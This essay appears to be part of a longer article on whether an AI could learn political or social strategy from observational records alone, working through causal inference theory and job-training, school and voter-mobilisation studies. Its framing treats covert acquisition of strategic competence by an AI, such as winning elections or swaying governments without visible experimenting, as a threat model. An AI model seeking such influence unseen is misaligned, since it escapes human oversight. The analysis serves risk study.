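# Can an AI learn to act strategically in society without experimenting on it?

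## What can and cannot be learned from records

Most of what an AI system knows about people comes from records, which are data about what people did and what followed, collected without any action by the system. Examples include news archives, voter files, court judgments and logs of online behaviour. A system can use records to describe a society and often to predict it. To act in a society, it also has to know what its own actions would change, which is a different kind of knowledge. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines the field that deals with this difference as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and adds that it needs assumptions that the study of mere associations does not. To intervene is to set the value of something in the world rather than observe it.

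Whether an AI can learn strategy from records alone affects how it might become dangerous. Strategic competence is the ability to make and carry out plans that succeed even when other people respond, adapt or resist, such as plans to win an election or talk a government out of a regulation. If the only way to validate such plans is to try them, an AI would need live trials, in which it intervenes on real people to see the result, before it became competent. It would learn slowly, because elections are years apart, and visibly, because people tend to notice meddling in them. If records are enough, the AI could be competent at its first attempt without anyone having seen it practise.

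### Seeing and doing

Suppose a town, Northfield, has 1,000 voters. Half are keen and have an 80% chance of voting. The other half are reluctant and have a 30% chance. Before an election, a campaign sends canvassers to visit 500 voters. The canvassers prefer a friendly reception, so they visit 400 keen voters and only 100 reluctant ones. The visits have no effect on anyone.

| | Visited | of whom voted | Not visited | of whom voted |
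|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Reluctant | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| All | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row will find that turnout was 70% among the visited and 40% among the rest, and may well credit the canvassers with the 30-point difference. But the true treatment effect, the difference between the outcome with an action and what would have happened without it, is zero. Keenness is a confounder because it influences both who is visited and who votes, which distorts the comparison. Keen people make up 80% of the visited and 20% of the rest, a difference of 60 points, and keenness raises turnout by 50 points, so it accounts for the whole gap (0.6 × 50 = 30 points).

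The campaign could have avoided this error by recording who was keen. Among the keen, 80% voted whether or not they were visited, and among the reluctant, 30% did. The general method is to compare outcomes with and without the action within each group, then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. In the notation of causal inference, P(vote | visit) is the share of voters among people who happened to receive a visit, which is 70%. P(vote | do(visit)) is the share who would vote if the campaign visited everybody, which is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%. P(vote | do(no visit)) is also 55%.

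In another town, Southfield, every resident votes with a probability of 40% if left alone and 70% after a visit, and the campaign chose its 500 addresses at random. Its file is the same as Northfield's, with 350 votes from the 500 people visited and 200 from the 500 not visited. Yet if the campaign visits everyone next time, Northfield will cast 550 votes and Southfield 700. If it visits no one, Northfield will again cast 550 and Southfield 400. A bigger file would not help tell the towns apart, since a million residents in the same proportions would only give the same 70% and 40% more precisely.

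The file does rule out some answers. Of the 500 people visited, 350 voted. The file doesn't show how many of the other 500 would have voted after a visit, so visiting everybody would bring between 350 and 850 votes. Of the 500 people not visited, 200 voted, so visiting nobody would bring between 200 and 700. The effect of a visit therefore lies between minus 35 and plus 65 percentage points, so visits could either raise or lower turnout.

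In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) construct an example of a clinic whose records make the worse of two treatments look better. The doctors give the better treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients, who will not recover on either, and the worse one to everybody else. If 40% of all patients would recover on the better treatment and 20% on the worse, the records show a recovery rate of zero for the better treatment and 25% for the worse.

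A randomised experiment would distinguish the two towns. It assigns the treatment by chance, such as a coin toss, so that the groups differ only by luck. In Northfield, each group would contain about 250 keen and 250 reluctant people, and 55% of each group would vote. In Southfield, the 30-point gap between the groups would remain.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. In his note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, inferring an election result from a survey is an example of seeing, and asking whether an aspirin will cure a headache is an example of doing. Imagining means asking what would have happened if someone had acted differently, given what did happen, such as whether a minister who resigned after a leak would have resigned without it.

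Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020) that these levels almost never coincide. Their proof concerns structural causal models, which consist of a list of variables, a rule that computes each variable from other variables and unrecorded background factors, and a probability distribution over those background factors. Northfield and Southfield are two such models. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other rule unchanged. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions without added assumptions. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one in which the levels coincide.

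Records alone are never enough to predict the effects of every intervention. For any model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another that produces the same records but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables in the original depend on one another, the second model makes them all depend on a single hidden factor instead, much as hidden keenness replaces persuasion in Northfield. If the variables are independent, the second model adds a dependence that the records do not reveal. In one example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, yet treating everybody would raise recovery to three quarters, because the quarter of patients who would recover only if treated never receive the treatment. So a strategist who finds no correlation in the records also cannot conclude that an intervention would be useless.

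Experiments also have limits. If a trial finds that visits have no average effect on turnout, the visits may have affected nobody, or they may have brought half the people to the polls and discouraged the other half from voting. Choosing which individuals to visit therefore requires more than the average.

Neither more computing power nor more data changes this, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. Citing earlier work by Xia and colleagues, Thomas (2025) notes in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that a neural network, however expressive, cannot in general recover the effects of interventions from observational data alone. Thomas also argues that progress towards general intelligence is limited by theory, not by data or scale. That conclusion does not seem to follow from the theorem alone, because the text on which language models train is not purely observational. It includes many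 reports of what happened when somebody did something.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) counts the bits that someone with perfect observational data would still need to state the effects of every intervention on a single variable. In a political version of one of its constructions, ten committee members always vote unanimously, yes half of the time and no the other half. One member decides freely and each of the others copies a colleague. There are a billion possible patterns of who leads and who copies whom, and all of them produce the same voting record. Forcing each member in turn to vote no, over enough votes to rule out coincidence, would reveal the whole pattern. A denser construction has two layers of ten people and a common leader. If its pattern is chosen at random, no learner can recover the effects from records with a probability above one in 2^100.

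These are worst cases, chosen to be opaque, and real committees sometimes split their votes. Emadi also shows that knowing who influences whom reduces the missing information to a constant number of bits, however large the system, if the background factors are independent of one another and every combination of votes sometimes occurs. In another of Emadi's constructions, hidden common causes make the missing information grow in proportion to the number of variables, even though the learner knows who influences whom.

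Causal knowledge can sometimes be learned from records, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that it can't. Some of the best-known results in their field give the conditions under which it is possible. The theorem does mean that the knowledge that those conditions hold has to come from somewhere other than the records.

### What one has to assume

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions lead to good results, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The behaviour policy is the one that was in force when the records were made. In Northfield, it was to visit a keen person with a probability of 80% and a reluctant one with a probability of 20%. The target policy is the new one whose results the learner wants to know, such as visiting only reluctant people. Off-policy evaluation means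 using data gathered under a behaviour policy to estimate how well a target policy would do. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy for a sequence of decisions from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction.

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates from records usually assume that there are no unrecorded confounders, that the records cover the actions being evaluated, and that there is no spillover between people. The definition of an intervention includes a further assumption, that behaviour stays stable under the new policy.

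Assuming that there is no unrecorded confounder means assuming that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. In a hospital, the data would have to include all the information that clinicians use to choose a treatment, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025). This is a strong assumption wherever humans make the decisions. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) notes that work in reinforcement learning often relies on it without stating it. The paper also notes that driving algorithms that take a human driver's instincts as an input can outperform fully autonomous ones, which suggests that the assumption can fail because the human is responding to something absent from the recorded data.

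Politicians have much more of this private knowledge than drivers do. A party spends money where its own unpublished polls show a close race. A government makes a threat when its diplomats report that the other side is about to give in, and keeps quiet when they report the opposite. As a result, threats look more effective in the archives than they are. Nobody can test for this with the records alone, because Northfield and Southfield have identical records.

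An analyst can set a limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor could matter and compute the range of results that remain possible. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, known as sensitivity analysis. Suppose someone who has the canvassing file is sure that no hidden trait differs by more than 20 points between people who were visited and those who weren't, that none changes turnout by more than 50 points, and that a visit adds the same amount for everyone. The distortion is then at most 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 points either way, and the effect of a visit lies between 20 and 40 points. This range is reliable only if the limits are correct. In Northfield the trait differed by 60 points, so the analyst would be wrong.

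Coverage is the extent to which the records contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. Ge and colleagues state a strict version, in which every person had some chance of receiving every action. Judging one particular policy requires only that the behaviour policy sometimes took each action the target policy might take in the same situation. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) uses the word only for this weaker condition.

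If the Northfield canvassers had visited all 500 keen people and no reluctant ones, recording keenness would no longer help, because there would be no unvisited keen person to compare with a visited one. Similarly, a doctor at the clinic with every patient's age on file could not learn how young patients do on the better treatment, because none of them ever got it. According to *DOLCE* (2025), when a group has never received an option, the data contain no information about how that group would fare with it, and reweighting the old cases to resemble the new policy (importance weighting) cannot supply any.

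Coverage is harder to get for long plans. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the standard algorithms break down on fixed datasets because they search for the action with the highest estimated value, and the estimates are least reliable for actions that nobody in the data took. In experiments the survey cites, algorithms trained this way did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced the data. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering an action's estimated value more when there is less evidence about it. A pessimistic learner needs records only of the situations and actions that the best policy would pass through. But a plan with twenty choices between two options has more than a million possible courses. If only one of them succeeds and it is missing from the records, they contain no evidence about which first step is right.

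In politics, the interesting actions often have no precedent. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, King and Zeng (2007) warn that when a what-if question lies too far from the data, the answer rests on convenient modelling assumptions rather than evidence, and that standard statistical methods do not reveal this. A companion paper, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proves that inferences depend more on the choice of model the farther they go from the data. Both papers offer simple checks. Unlike confounding, poor coverage can be detected from the records, by looking for comparable cases on the recorded variables. A plan that relies on surprise will usually fail this check.

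The assumption of no spillover is that what the campaign does to one person does not affect what happens to another. It often fails because voters talk to each other. Suppose the 40% turnout among Southfield's unvisited people would have been 30% if canvassers had not visited their neighbours. Comparing 70% with 40% then understates the campaign's effect by ten points. The comparison misses other spillovers entirely. If the canvassing prompts a rival party to advertise to every household, turnout may change by the same amount among visited and unvisited people, leaving the difference between them unchanged. Randomisation does not solve this, because it determines who gets a visit but not who hears about it. Ge and colleagues add a related condition, that there be no different versions of the same action. Records may well use the same code for a visit from a neighbour and a visit from a paid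 stranger.

The remaining assumption is stability. When Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee define a policy intervention, they replace the rule that chose the action and leave all the other rules as they were. But people may respond to a new policy by changing their behaviour. A household may listen politely to one visit per election but stop opening the door if visits come every evening. People have long changed their behaviour in response to economic policy too. In a contest, opponents do so on purpose. A strategy that relies on them acting as they did in the records gives them a reason to act differently, and they need to notice it only once. Of the four assumptions, stability is the hardest to reconcile with strategic competence as defined above, because that definition includes opponents who respond and adapt.

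### Where an agent can get knowledge without acting

An agent that never intervenes still has four different sources to draw on, and they do not all require the same leap of faith.

Plain records are the most plentiful source, but they also require the most assumptions, since all four have to hold. Researchers have used them to estimate how job training affects earnings, how campaign contacts affect voters, and how online advertisements affect customers. They have also used recorded games of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game, as data for learning how to influence a human partner.

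A better source is a log in which someone else chose actions at random. News websites, for example, have sometimes shown visitors randomly picked articles. In such a log, no hidden factor determines who got which action, so the assumption about confounders holds by design, at least for the actions chosen at random. A learner can also reuse the log to evaluate policies that nobody ran.

The first HeartSteps trial, a medical case recounted in the survey of reinforcement learning for economics, enrolled 44 sedentary adults. Five times a day for 42 days, each available participant had a 0.6 probability of receiving a suggestion to be active. Liao and colleagues (2021) used the logs of 37 participants to compare three policies: never sending a suggestion, always sending one, and sending one only when the person was at home or at work. The home-or-work policy scored best, with roughly 55 more steps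 in the half hour after each decision than sending nothing, against an average of 248. But the margins of error for its advantage over both alternatives included zero. Randomising the suggestions removed bias from the comparison, but the estimates were still noisy because they came from only 37 people. Such logs also cover only actions that someone was willing to randomise, which in politics are much more often leaflets and phone calls than alliances or coups.

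An AI can also learn from the published results of other people's experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues draw a corollary from the causal hierarchy theorem that answering questions at one level takes knowledge from that level or a higher one, but the corollary does not require the AI to have gathered that knowledge itself. An AI that has read ten thousand reports of field experiments has learned from interventions, and the theorem does not prevent it from knowing their effects. It is harder to apply those results elsewhere. An experiment on postcards in one American state gives an average for that state in that year, and using it in another country assumes stability across places as well as policies. Having language models predict the results of experiments tests how useful this source is. Transcripts of other people's experimenting may also teach an AI how to experiment.

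The last source is a simulator, a model of people or of an economy in which a learner can try a policy without touching the real one. A simulator is as good as the real world when the mechanism is fully known. Bareinboim and colleagues mention Newtonian physics and parts of molecular biology as fields where one can compute the effect of any intervention, and the board game Go, whose rules are complete and public, is another example. There is no complete set of rules for people, so somebody has to build the simulator out of records, experiments and guesses, and any mistake in them becomes part of it. If the Northfield campaign builds a simulator on the belief that its canvassers win votes, it can send simulated canvassers to every door, and every run will predict 700 votes for a town that will cast 550. Researchers have nonetheless relied heavily on simulators in designing economic policy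 and in the negotiation game Diplomacy, where programs practise against copies of themselves.

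## Job training: estimates from records checked against randomised trials

Economists have spent forty years testing the assumptions behind plain records on job training, where they can often estimate how much a programme raises participants' earnings from both a randomised experiment and records. Confounders can bias the estimates from records in either direction. A programme will look better than it is if ambitious people enrol more often, because they would have earned more anyway, and worse if people enrol because they have just lost a job.

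### LaLonde's test

In the mid-1970s, the American National Supported Work Demonstration gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and school dropouts. It selected applicants at random. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. He then tested whether the methods economists used when they had no experiment would produce the same estimate as the experiment.

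For men, the experiment showed a gain of $886 a year, in 1982 dollars. Simple comparisons with the men in each of the two surveys gave losses of $15,578 and $8,870. Most men in the surveys had steady jobs, while those in the programme had earned very little before it. Adjusting for age, schooling and race roughly halved the errors, but the estimates were still losses of $8,067 and $4,416.

Some of the more elaborate methods, which used earlier earnings or a more similar comparison group, came much closer. But the estimates varied so widely that an economist without the experiment could not have known which to believe. LaLonde also found that estimates could pass the usual statistical checks and still differ from the experimental result.

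### Matching and propensity scores

In much of the later work, researchers tried to build a better comparison group. The simplest method is matching. For each trainee, the analyst finds someone who did not enrol but has the same recorded traits, subtracts that person's later earnings from the trainee's, and averages the differences. This is easy with two or three traits, but with twenty, most trainees have no exact match.

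A propensity score reduces all the traits to one number, the probability that a person with those traits enrols. Suppose 1,000 young dropouts and 500 older factory workers each have a 10% chance of enrolling. About 100 dropouts and 50 workers will enrol, and 900 dropouts and 450 workers won't. There are two dropouts for every worker among both those who enrol and those who don't, so the analyst can compare these two groups without matching dropouts to dropouts. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if comparing people with the same traits removes the confounding, so does comparing people with the same score.

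The analyst first fits a model that predicts enrolment from the recorded traits and uses it to give everyone a score. To deal with poor coverage, the analyst discards people whose scores have no counterpart in the other group. The analyst then pairs each trainee with the non-participants whose scores are closest, or gives the non-participants weights. A non-participant with a score of 10% gets a weight of one ninth, so 1,350 of them count as 150. Before looking at earnings, the analyst checks that traits such as age and schooling are now balanced between the groups, and changes the model if they aren't. None of these steps corrects for a confounder that is missing from the records, except where it is correlated with a recorded trait.

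Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba applied propensity scores to LaLonde's data in 1999 and came close to the experimental result. They kept only the 445 of the original 722 men who had two years of earlier earnings on record. The experiment showed a gain of $1,794 for this group. Dehejia and Wahba discarded most people in the larger survey because they were so unlike the trainees. They estimated a gain of roughly $1,600 to $1,700 using those who remained.

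Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied in 2005 that this success depended on the choice of men and on the variables in the score. When they used the same approach on LaLonde's full sample, or on a different subset of it, the errors were much larger. They blamed much of this on the data, because the surveys measured earnings differently from the experiment and most of the people in them lived in other local job markets. Dehejia answered that an analyst has to choose a new score model for each sample, and that Smith and Todd had reused one that did not balance the traits in their samples. He may be right, but balance on recorded traits is no evidence of balance on unrecorded ones, so researchers still needed the experiment to tell which estimates were good.

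Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed the data in 2025 with newer methods and found that most of them give similar answers once the two groups are similar enough. Those answers could still be wrong, because the methods may all fail to adjust for the same confounder. Imbens and Xu therefore recommend placebo tests, such as estimating the programme's "effect" on earnings in a year before it began. The true effect is zero, so any other result is a sign of confounding. LaLonde's survey comparisons often fail this test. A placebo test needs no experiment, so it is one of the few checks available to someone who has only records. But passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, because a confounder may appear only when people enrol.

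### Tax records for the whole country

LaLonde's larger survey group contained 15,992 people, with little information about each. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, repeated the exercise with the tax records of 327 million American adults and 37 randomised trials. The trials, run between 2000 and 2019, covered 24 programmes, from information technology courses to subsidised jobs for people on welfare.

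Each of the "digital twins" in the title is a prediction of what a trainee would have earned without the programme, based on the records of real people who did not take part. The twins are not simulated people, and no AI plays the part of a trainee. They are not individual lookalikes either, which would be hard to find because even a coarse description of a person, by earnings bracket in each of five years, industry in two years and county, has about 10 trillion possible values, 100,000 times the number of working-age adults in the country.

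Chetty and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on non-participants of similar ages in the same counties to predict later earnings from work history, family circumstances and neighbourhood. If trainees went on to earn $30,000 on average and the model predicted that they would have earned $22,000 without the programme, the first estimate of the effect would be $8,000. A second model estimated propensity scores, which the researchers used to weight the non-participants so that they resembled the trainees. If the first model's predictions for this weighted group were $500 too low on average, the estimate would fall to $7,500. Combining an outcome model with a propensity model is called double machine learning. Here, the outcome model did nearly as well by itself. Neither model used data from the trials' control groups.

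The estimates from records were close to the experimental ones. Year Up United gives disadvantaged young adults a year of classes and an internship. Its trial found a gain of $9,627 a year, and the estimate from records was $10,116. The figures were $8,747 and $8,497 for a New York course in information technology, and $2,004 and $1,913 for a subsidised jobs programme in Los Angeles. Across all 37 trials, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.93.

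Trials have errors of their own, because one group may by chance contain more people who were going to do well. Part of any disagreement between a trial and the records therefore comes from the trial. The typical difference (the root mean square, in which errors in opposite directions do not cancel) was $2,333. Some of this was due to chance, which produced typical errors of $1,366 in the trials' control groups and $795 in the predictions. Subtracting the squares of these two errors from the square of the total and taking the square root leaves a typical bias of $1,717 a year. The programmes' effects ranged from a loss of $1,188 to a gain of $27,303, so an error of this size would rarely make a very good programme look useless.

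Chetty and colleagues estimate that their method has a total error, including chance, of $2,073, compared with $2,126 for the trials. The small advantage comes from an adjustment for size, since programmes usually have more participants than their trials do. With the same number of trainees as the trials, the error from records would be $2,257. Each figure is uncertain by about $400, so it is safer to call the two methods equally accurate than to call records more accurate. Raj Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, an organisation that builds on these methods to invest in training programmes, so he has an interest in their success.

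Some confounding remained, since a joint test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased in all 37 trials. The error was clearest in the year of enrolment, when many adults had just lost a job. The model had data only from earlier years, so it overestimated the control group's earnings. By the second year those earnings had recovered and the predictions were accurate again. If people had enrolled because of a lasting illness instead, the error would presumably have persisted.

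Chetty and colleagues ran older and newer methods on the same 37 trials to find out why they had succeeded where LaLonde's methods had failed. The table gives the typical bias of each combination, in dollars a year. The national samples also have the advantage of including only people who are close in age to the trainees and live in the same counties.

| Variables | Linear regression, survey-sized sample | Linear regression, national sample | Machine learning, survey-sized sample | Machine learning, national sample |
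|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's | 4,485 | 3,746 | 3,397 | 3,279 |
| The same plus a second year of earnings | 3,960 | 3,753 | 2,971 | 2,907 |
| Five years of work history, industry, family and neighbourhood | 3,365 | 2,698 | 2,769 | 1,717 |

Even with a modern algorithm and a national sample, an estimate that uses LaLonde's variables is still biased by $3,279. Imbens and Xu likewise found that double machine learning brought little benefit on LaLonde's original survey data. The larger national sample improved the regression mostly through the choice of people of the right age and place, rather than through the number of people. Better variables help more, but only with a flexible model and enough people to fit it.

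Work history was the most useful information. A model given only people's sex, age and family circumstances had a typical bias of $10,603, and one given only where they lived had a bias of $13,021. With work history alone the bias was $3,822, and adding the other two groups of variables reduced it to $1,717. Tax forms do not record diligence or poor health, but both have probably affected a person's earnings for years before enrolment, so controlling for past earnings controls for much of their influence. An AI learning strategy from records would similarly need data on past behaviour that was influenced by the same hidden reasons as the action being studied. Such data plausibly exist for voters, whose past turnout is recorded, but are much less likely to exist for governments that act on private information.

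### Correcting a long-term estimate with a short experiment

When the records lack such a trace, a small experiment can sometimes supply the missing information. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020) illustrate this with class size in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects on Long Term Outcomes*. In Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment, schools assigned young pupils at random to small or regular classes. Small classes raised test scores in third grade, at about age nine, by 0.181 points, on a scale where pupils in regular classes averaged about zero. But in New York's school records, pupils from small classes scored 0.087 points lower than other pupils in third grade and 0.183 points lower in eighth grade. A school system that took these records at face value would make its classes larger.

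A likely explanation is that pupils who were going to do badly were more often in schools with small classes. If small classes help New York's pupils as much as Tennessee's, pupils in small classes should have been 0.181 points ahead in third grade. They were 0.087 points behind, so without the small classes they would have been 0.268 points behind, which is the size of the selection bias.

The records follow the same pupils over time, so they can show how much of this disadvantage remains by eighth grade. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pupil who is one point behind in third grade is typically 0.8 points behind in eighth. The initial disadvantage would then account for an eighth-grade gap of 0.8 × 0.268, or 0.214 points. The actual gap is only 0.183, so the corrected estimate would be that small classes raised eighth-grade scores by about 0.03 points, which reverses the sign of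 the uncorrected estimate.

Athey and colleagues apply the same idea to each pupil. To estimate how pupils in small classes would have done in regular ones, they subtract the experimental effect from those pupils' third-grade scores. They then compare the eighth-grade scores of pupils from small and regular classes whose third-grade scores are similar after this adjustment. With the correction, the estimated effect of small classes on eighth-grade scores became positive.

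*The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025) is a later version of the work that extends it to high school graduation. The uncorrected estimates for test scores again had the wrong sign, and adjusting for the pupils' recorded traits did not change them. The corrected estimates matched the experiment. They imply that reducing class sizes by 25% raises the graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points.

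The correction assumes that the same hidden factors distort both the short-term and long-term comparisons, which Athey and colleagues call latent unconfoundedness. Suppose schools also put disruptive pupils in small classes, and these pupils do well in tests at age nine but drop out at sixteen. Their third-grade scores would not reveal the problem, and the estimated effect on graduation would be too low. The method also assumes that an experiment in Tennessee applies to New York once the analyst has adjusted for recorded differences between the pupils. If small classes actually harm pupils in New York, the records would disagree with the experiment just as they would if hidden factors had distorted the comparison, and the analyst could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

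If both assumptions hold, the need for live trials slows learning less than the years between elections suggest. An experiment lasting a few weeks could correct estimates from records that cover a decade, and somebody else may already have run it. To learn how a campaign affects people's later loyalty to a party, an AI might need only a published trial of its effect on their opinions after a month, and records that follow people's opinions and votes for years. It would still have to assume that whatever led the campaign to choose the people it reached affected their later loyalty only through the opinions they would have held at one month.

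### Programmes without a trial

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programmes in the United States have had a randomised trial, so good records are useful mainly for evaluating the rest. Social Finance Institute's *Using Big Data to Understand What Works* describes a project with Chetty's research group, Opportunity Insights, to evaluate many more training providers in this way.

Records may be more useful than an old trial. Chetty and colleagues estimate that Year Up United raised annual earnings by $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007, $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017 and $9,077 for those who enrolled in 2022. The effect also varied widely between cities. In a city where the effect was one standard deviation above average, the result of the 2013–2014 trial would be wrong by about $7,050, compared with about $2,073 for an estimate from that city's own records. Someone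 who relies on trials therefore has to keep repeating them as programmes and places change, while records accumulate without further experiments.

Those cities and years had no trial to check against, so the $2,073 depends on the assumption that the bias in a new case comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials. Chetty and colleagues consider this credible only for programmes with similar participants and similar ways of choosing them, and they leave open whether the method can work for young people and immigrants without a work history. The bias also varied by type of programme within the 37 trials. Its estimated size falls from $1,717 to zero when the welfare-to-work and subsidised-employment programmes are excluded. Someone evaluating another welfare-to-work programme should therefore expect an error larger than $1,717.

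Chetty and colleagues also assume no spillover, and agreement with the trials does not test this. If a trainee gets a job that would otherwise have gone to a stranger, the stranger's loss will appear in neither the trial nor the records. Stability is less worrying here than in politics, since nobody is trying to defeat a job training programme.

Similar methods had substantial bias, however, when other researchers tried them on Facebook advertisements without seeing the bidding data that determined who saw which advertisement. Chetty and colleagues therefore say that each new field needs its own experiments to measure the error. An AI with access to the tax records, which the Census Bureau keeps in a secure facility, could have produced the same job training estimates without any trials. It would not have known whether they were typically wrong by $1,717 or, like those from LaLonde's regression,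 by $4,485. It could have found out from trials that other people had already run, but no such trials exist for actions that nobody has randomised.

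## Voter mobilisation and online advertising: why more data may not help

Estimates of the effects of job training became fairly accurate once researchers could adjust for years of past earnings, which reflected things that tax forms do not record. Researchers can adjust for past voting in a similar way, because American states keep records of who voted in each election. *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment* (Arceneaux, Gerber and Green, 2005) tested whether these records are enough to measure the effect of a phone call reminding people to vote.

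### Phone calls in Iowa and Michigan

Before the 2002 midterm elections, the researchers chose 60,000 households at random from the voter files of Iowa and Michigan. They paid two companies to phone one voter in each household with a short non-partisan message. A few counties supplied no voting records, which left 59,972 people in the group to be called and 1,845,348 in the control group. The callers reached 25,043 people, or 42% of the group to be called.

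The experimental estimate compares everybody on the call list, including those who never picked up, with the whole control group. A call cannot affect someone who did not take it, so the analyst divides the difference in turnout by 0.42, the share of the list reached, to get the effect on the people who were reached. That effect was 0.4 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, was 0.5 points, so the calls may have had no effect.

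Arceneaux and colleagues then treated the same data as if there had been no experiment. They compared people the callers reached with people they did not call or could not reach, and found that turnout was 6.2 points higher among those reached. Next they looked for people of the same age, sex, household size, district and voting record in 1998 and 2000 to compare with those reached. They found exact matches for 91% of the people reached, and the difference fell to 2.8 points, with a standard error of at most 0.4. At 50 cents a call, that estimate implies a cost of $18 per extra vote, while the experimental estimate implies $125.

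The two estimates differ because people who answer the phone and listen to a stranger's message are more likely to vote than their records suggest. Someone who has recently moved away or fallen ill, for example, may neither answer nor vote, and records of two elections from years earlier will not show this. Matching made the groups almost identical on every recorded trait, so the usual check for balance did not detect the problem. Using a longer voting history, covering every primary, special and general election since 1998, lowered the estimate only to 2.2 points.

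Enlarging the comparison group did not improve the matched estimate either. The estimate hardly changed as the researchers increased the group from 100,000 people to 1.8 million, and it got worse when they added 569,607 people with unlisted phone numbers. The callers could not phone these people, who evidently voted less than others with the same recorded traits. An analyst using an ordinary survey would include such people without noticing, because surveys rarely record whose phone numbers a campaign has.

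| Sample | Effect in the experiment (points) | Effect by exact matching (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed numbers | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Listed and unlisted numbers | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Company that reached 49% of its list (listed numbers) | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Company that reached 34% of its list (listed numbers) | 0.6 | 4.7 |

The last two rows would mislead a campaign choosing between the companies. Both companies used the same script, and the experiment found no significant difference between them. But one company made fewer attempts per person, so it mostly reached people who were easy to reach, and these were probably the keenest voters. Matching therefore made its calls look more than three times as effective as the other company's.

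### The illusion of learning

In *The illusion of learning from observational research* (Gerber, Green and Kaplan, 2004), two of the three researchers had already given a general reason for distrusting such estimates. The paper models an analyst who wants to combine an experiment with a set of records. The experiment has only sampling error, which shrinks as the number of people grows. The records have both sampling error and a bias of unknown size. Suppose the analyst thinks the bias is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of b. More records reduce the sampling error but not b.

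If s is the standard error of the experiment and t is the sampling error of the records, the best combined estimate gives the records a weight of s² / (s² + t² + b²) and the experiment the rest. If the analyst has no idea how large the bias might be, b is infinite and the records get zero weight, however many there are. The chapter's title refers to this extreme case, in which the records look informative but don't improve the estimate.

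If b is finite, records have some value, and we can calculate how much. Suppose an experiment splits N people into two groups of N/2 and calls everyone in one group. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome such as voting is at most 1/4 per person, so the variance of the difference between the groups' voting rates is at most 2 × (1/4) / (N/2), or 1/N. The standard error is therefore at most 1/√N. With 400 people that is 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

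Now suppose b is also 5 points and the analyst has a million records, half of them of people who got a call. The sampling error is about 0.1 points, so the total error is √(5² + 0.1²), or 5.001 points. A million records therefore give about the same precision as an experiment on 400 people, and so would a billion. Adding the million records to an experiment on 10,000 people gives the precision of an experiment on 10,400.

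Better records can be far more useful, because their value is inversely proportional to the square of b. Halving the bias to 2.5 points makes them equivalent to an experiment on 1,600 people, and reducing it to one point makes them equivalent to one on 10,000. How much the bias matters also depends on the size of the effect. In the job training estimates, the bias was small compared with the gains from the best programmes. But a bias of two or three points makes it impossible to measure the effect of a phone call that adds less than one point.

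The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky argues in *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research* (2018), which summarises an essay he wrote with Andrew Little, that researchers always have some idea of how large a bias could be. Someone with no idea would not be surprised even by a result showing that a short call raised turnout by 60 points. This seems right, and it means that b is never infinite. But it does not make the million records in the example more useful, because b was already only 5 points there.

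Achen, in *RCTs versus Observational Research*, objects that the model is too favourable to experiments. We may learn little about Democrats in a Louisiana general election from an experiment in a Michigan Republican primary, and enlarging the experiment will not help. Achen therefore adds a second unknown bias, which arises when results from one place are applied to another. If that bias also has a standard deviation of 5 points, a Michigan experiment on a million people is no more informative about Louisiana than a local experiment on 400, and the analyst should give it the same weight as a million Louisiana records.

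Achen's correction matters for an AI that relies on other people's experiments, because the AI would face an error that reading more about Michigan could not remove. A live trial in Louisiana would avoid both kinds of bias, but it would have to be large if the effect were small. Measuring an effect of one percentage point with a standard error of half a point can take 40,000 people.

### Advertisements on Facebook

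The voter files may have contained too little about each person. Facebook has far more data about its users, and *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used that data to study 663 randomised trials of advertisements in the United States. The trials ran between November 2019 and March 2020 and produced 7.9 billion user observations. In each trial, Facebook withheld the advertisement from a random control group. Of the other users, typically 77% saw it and 23% did not, for mostly non-random reasons.

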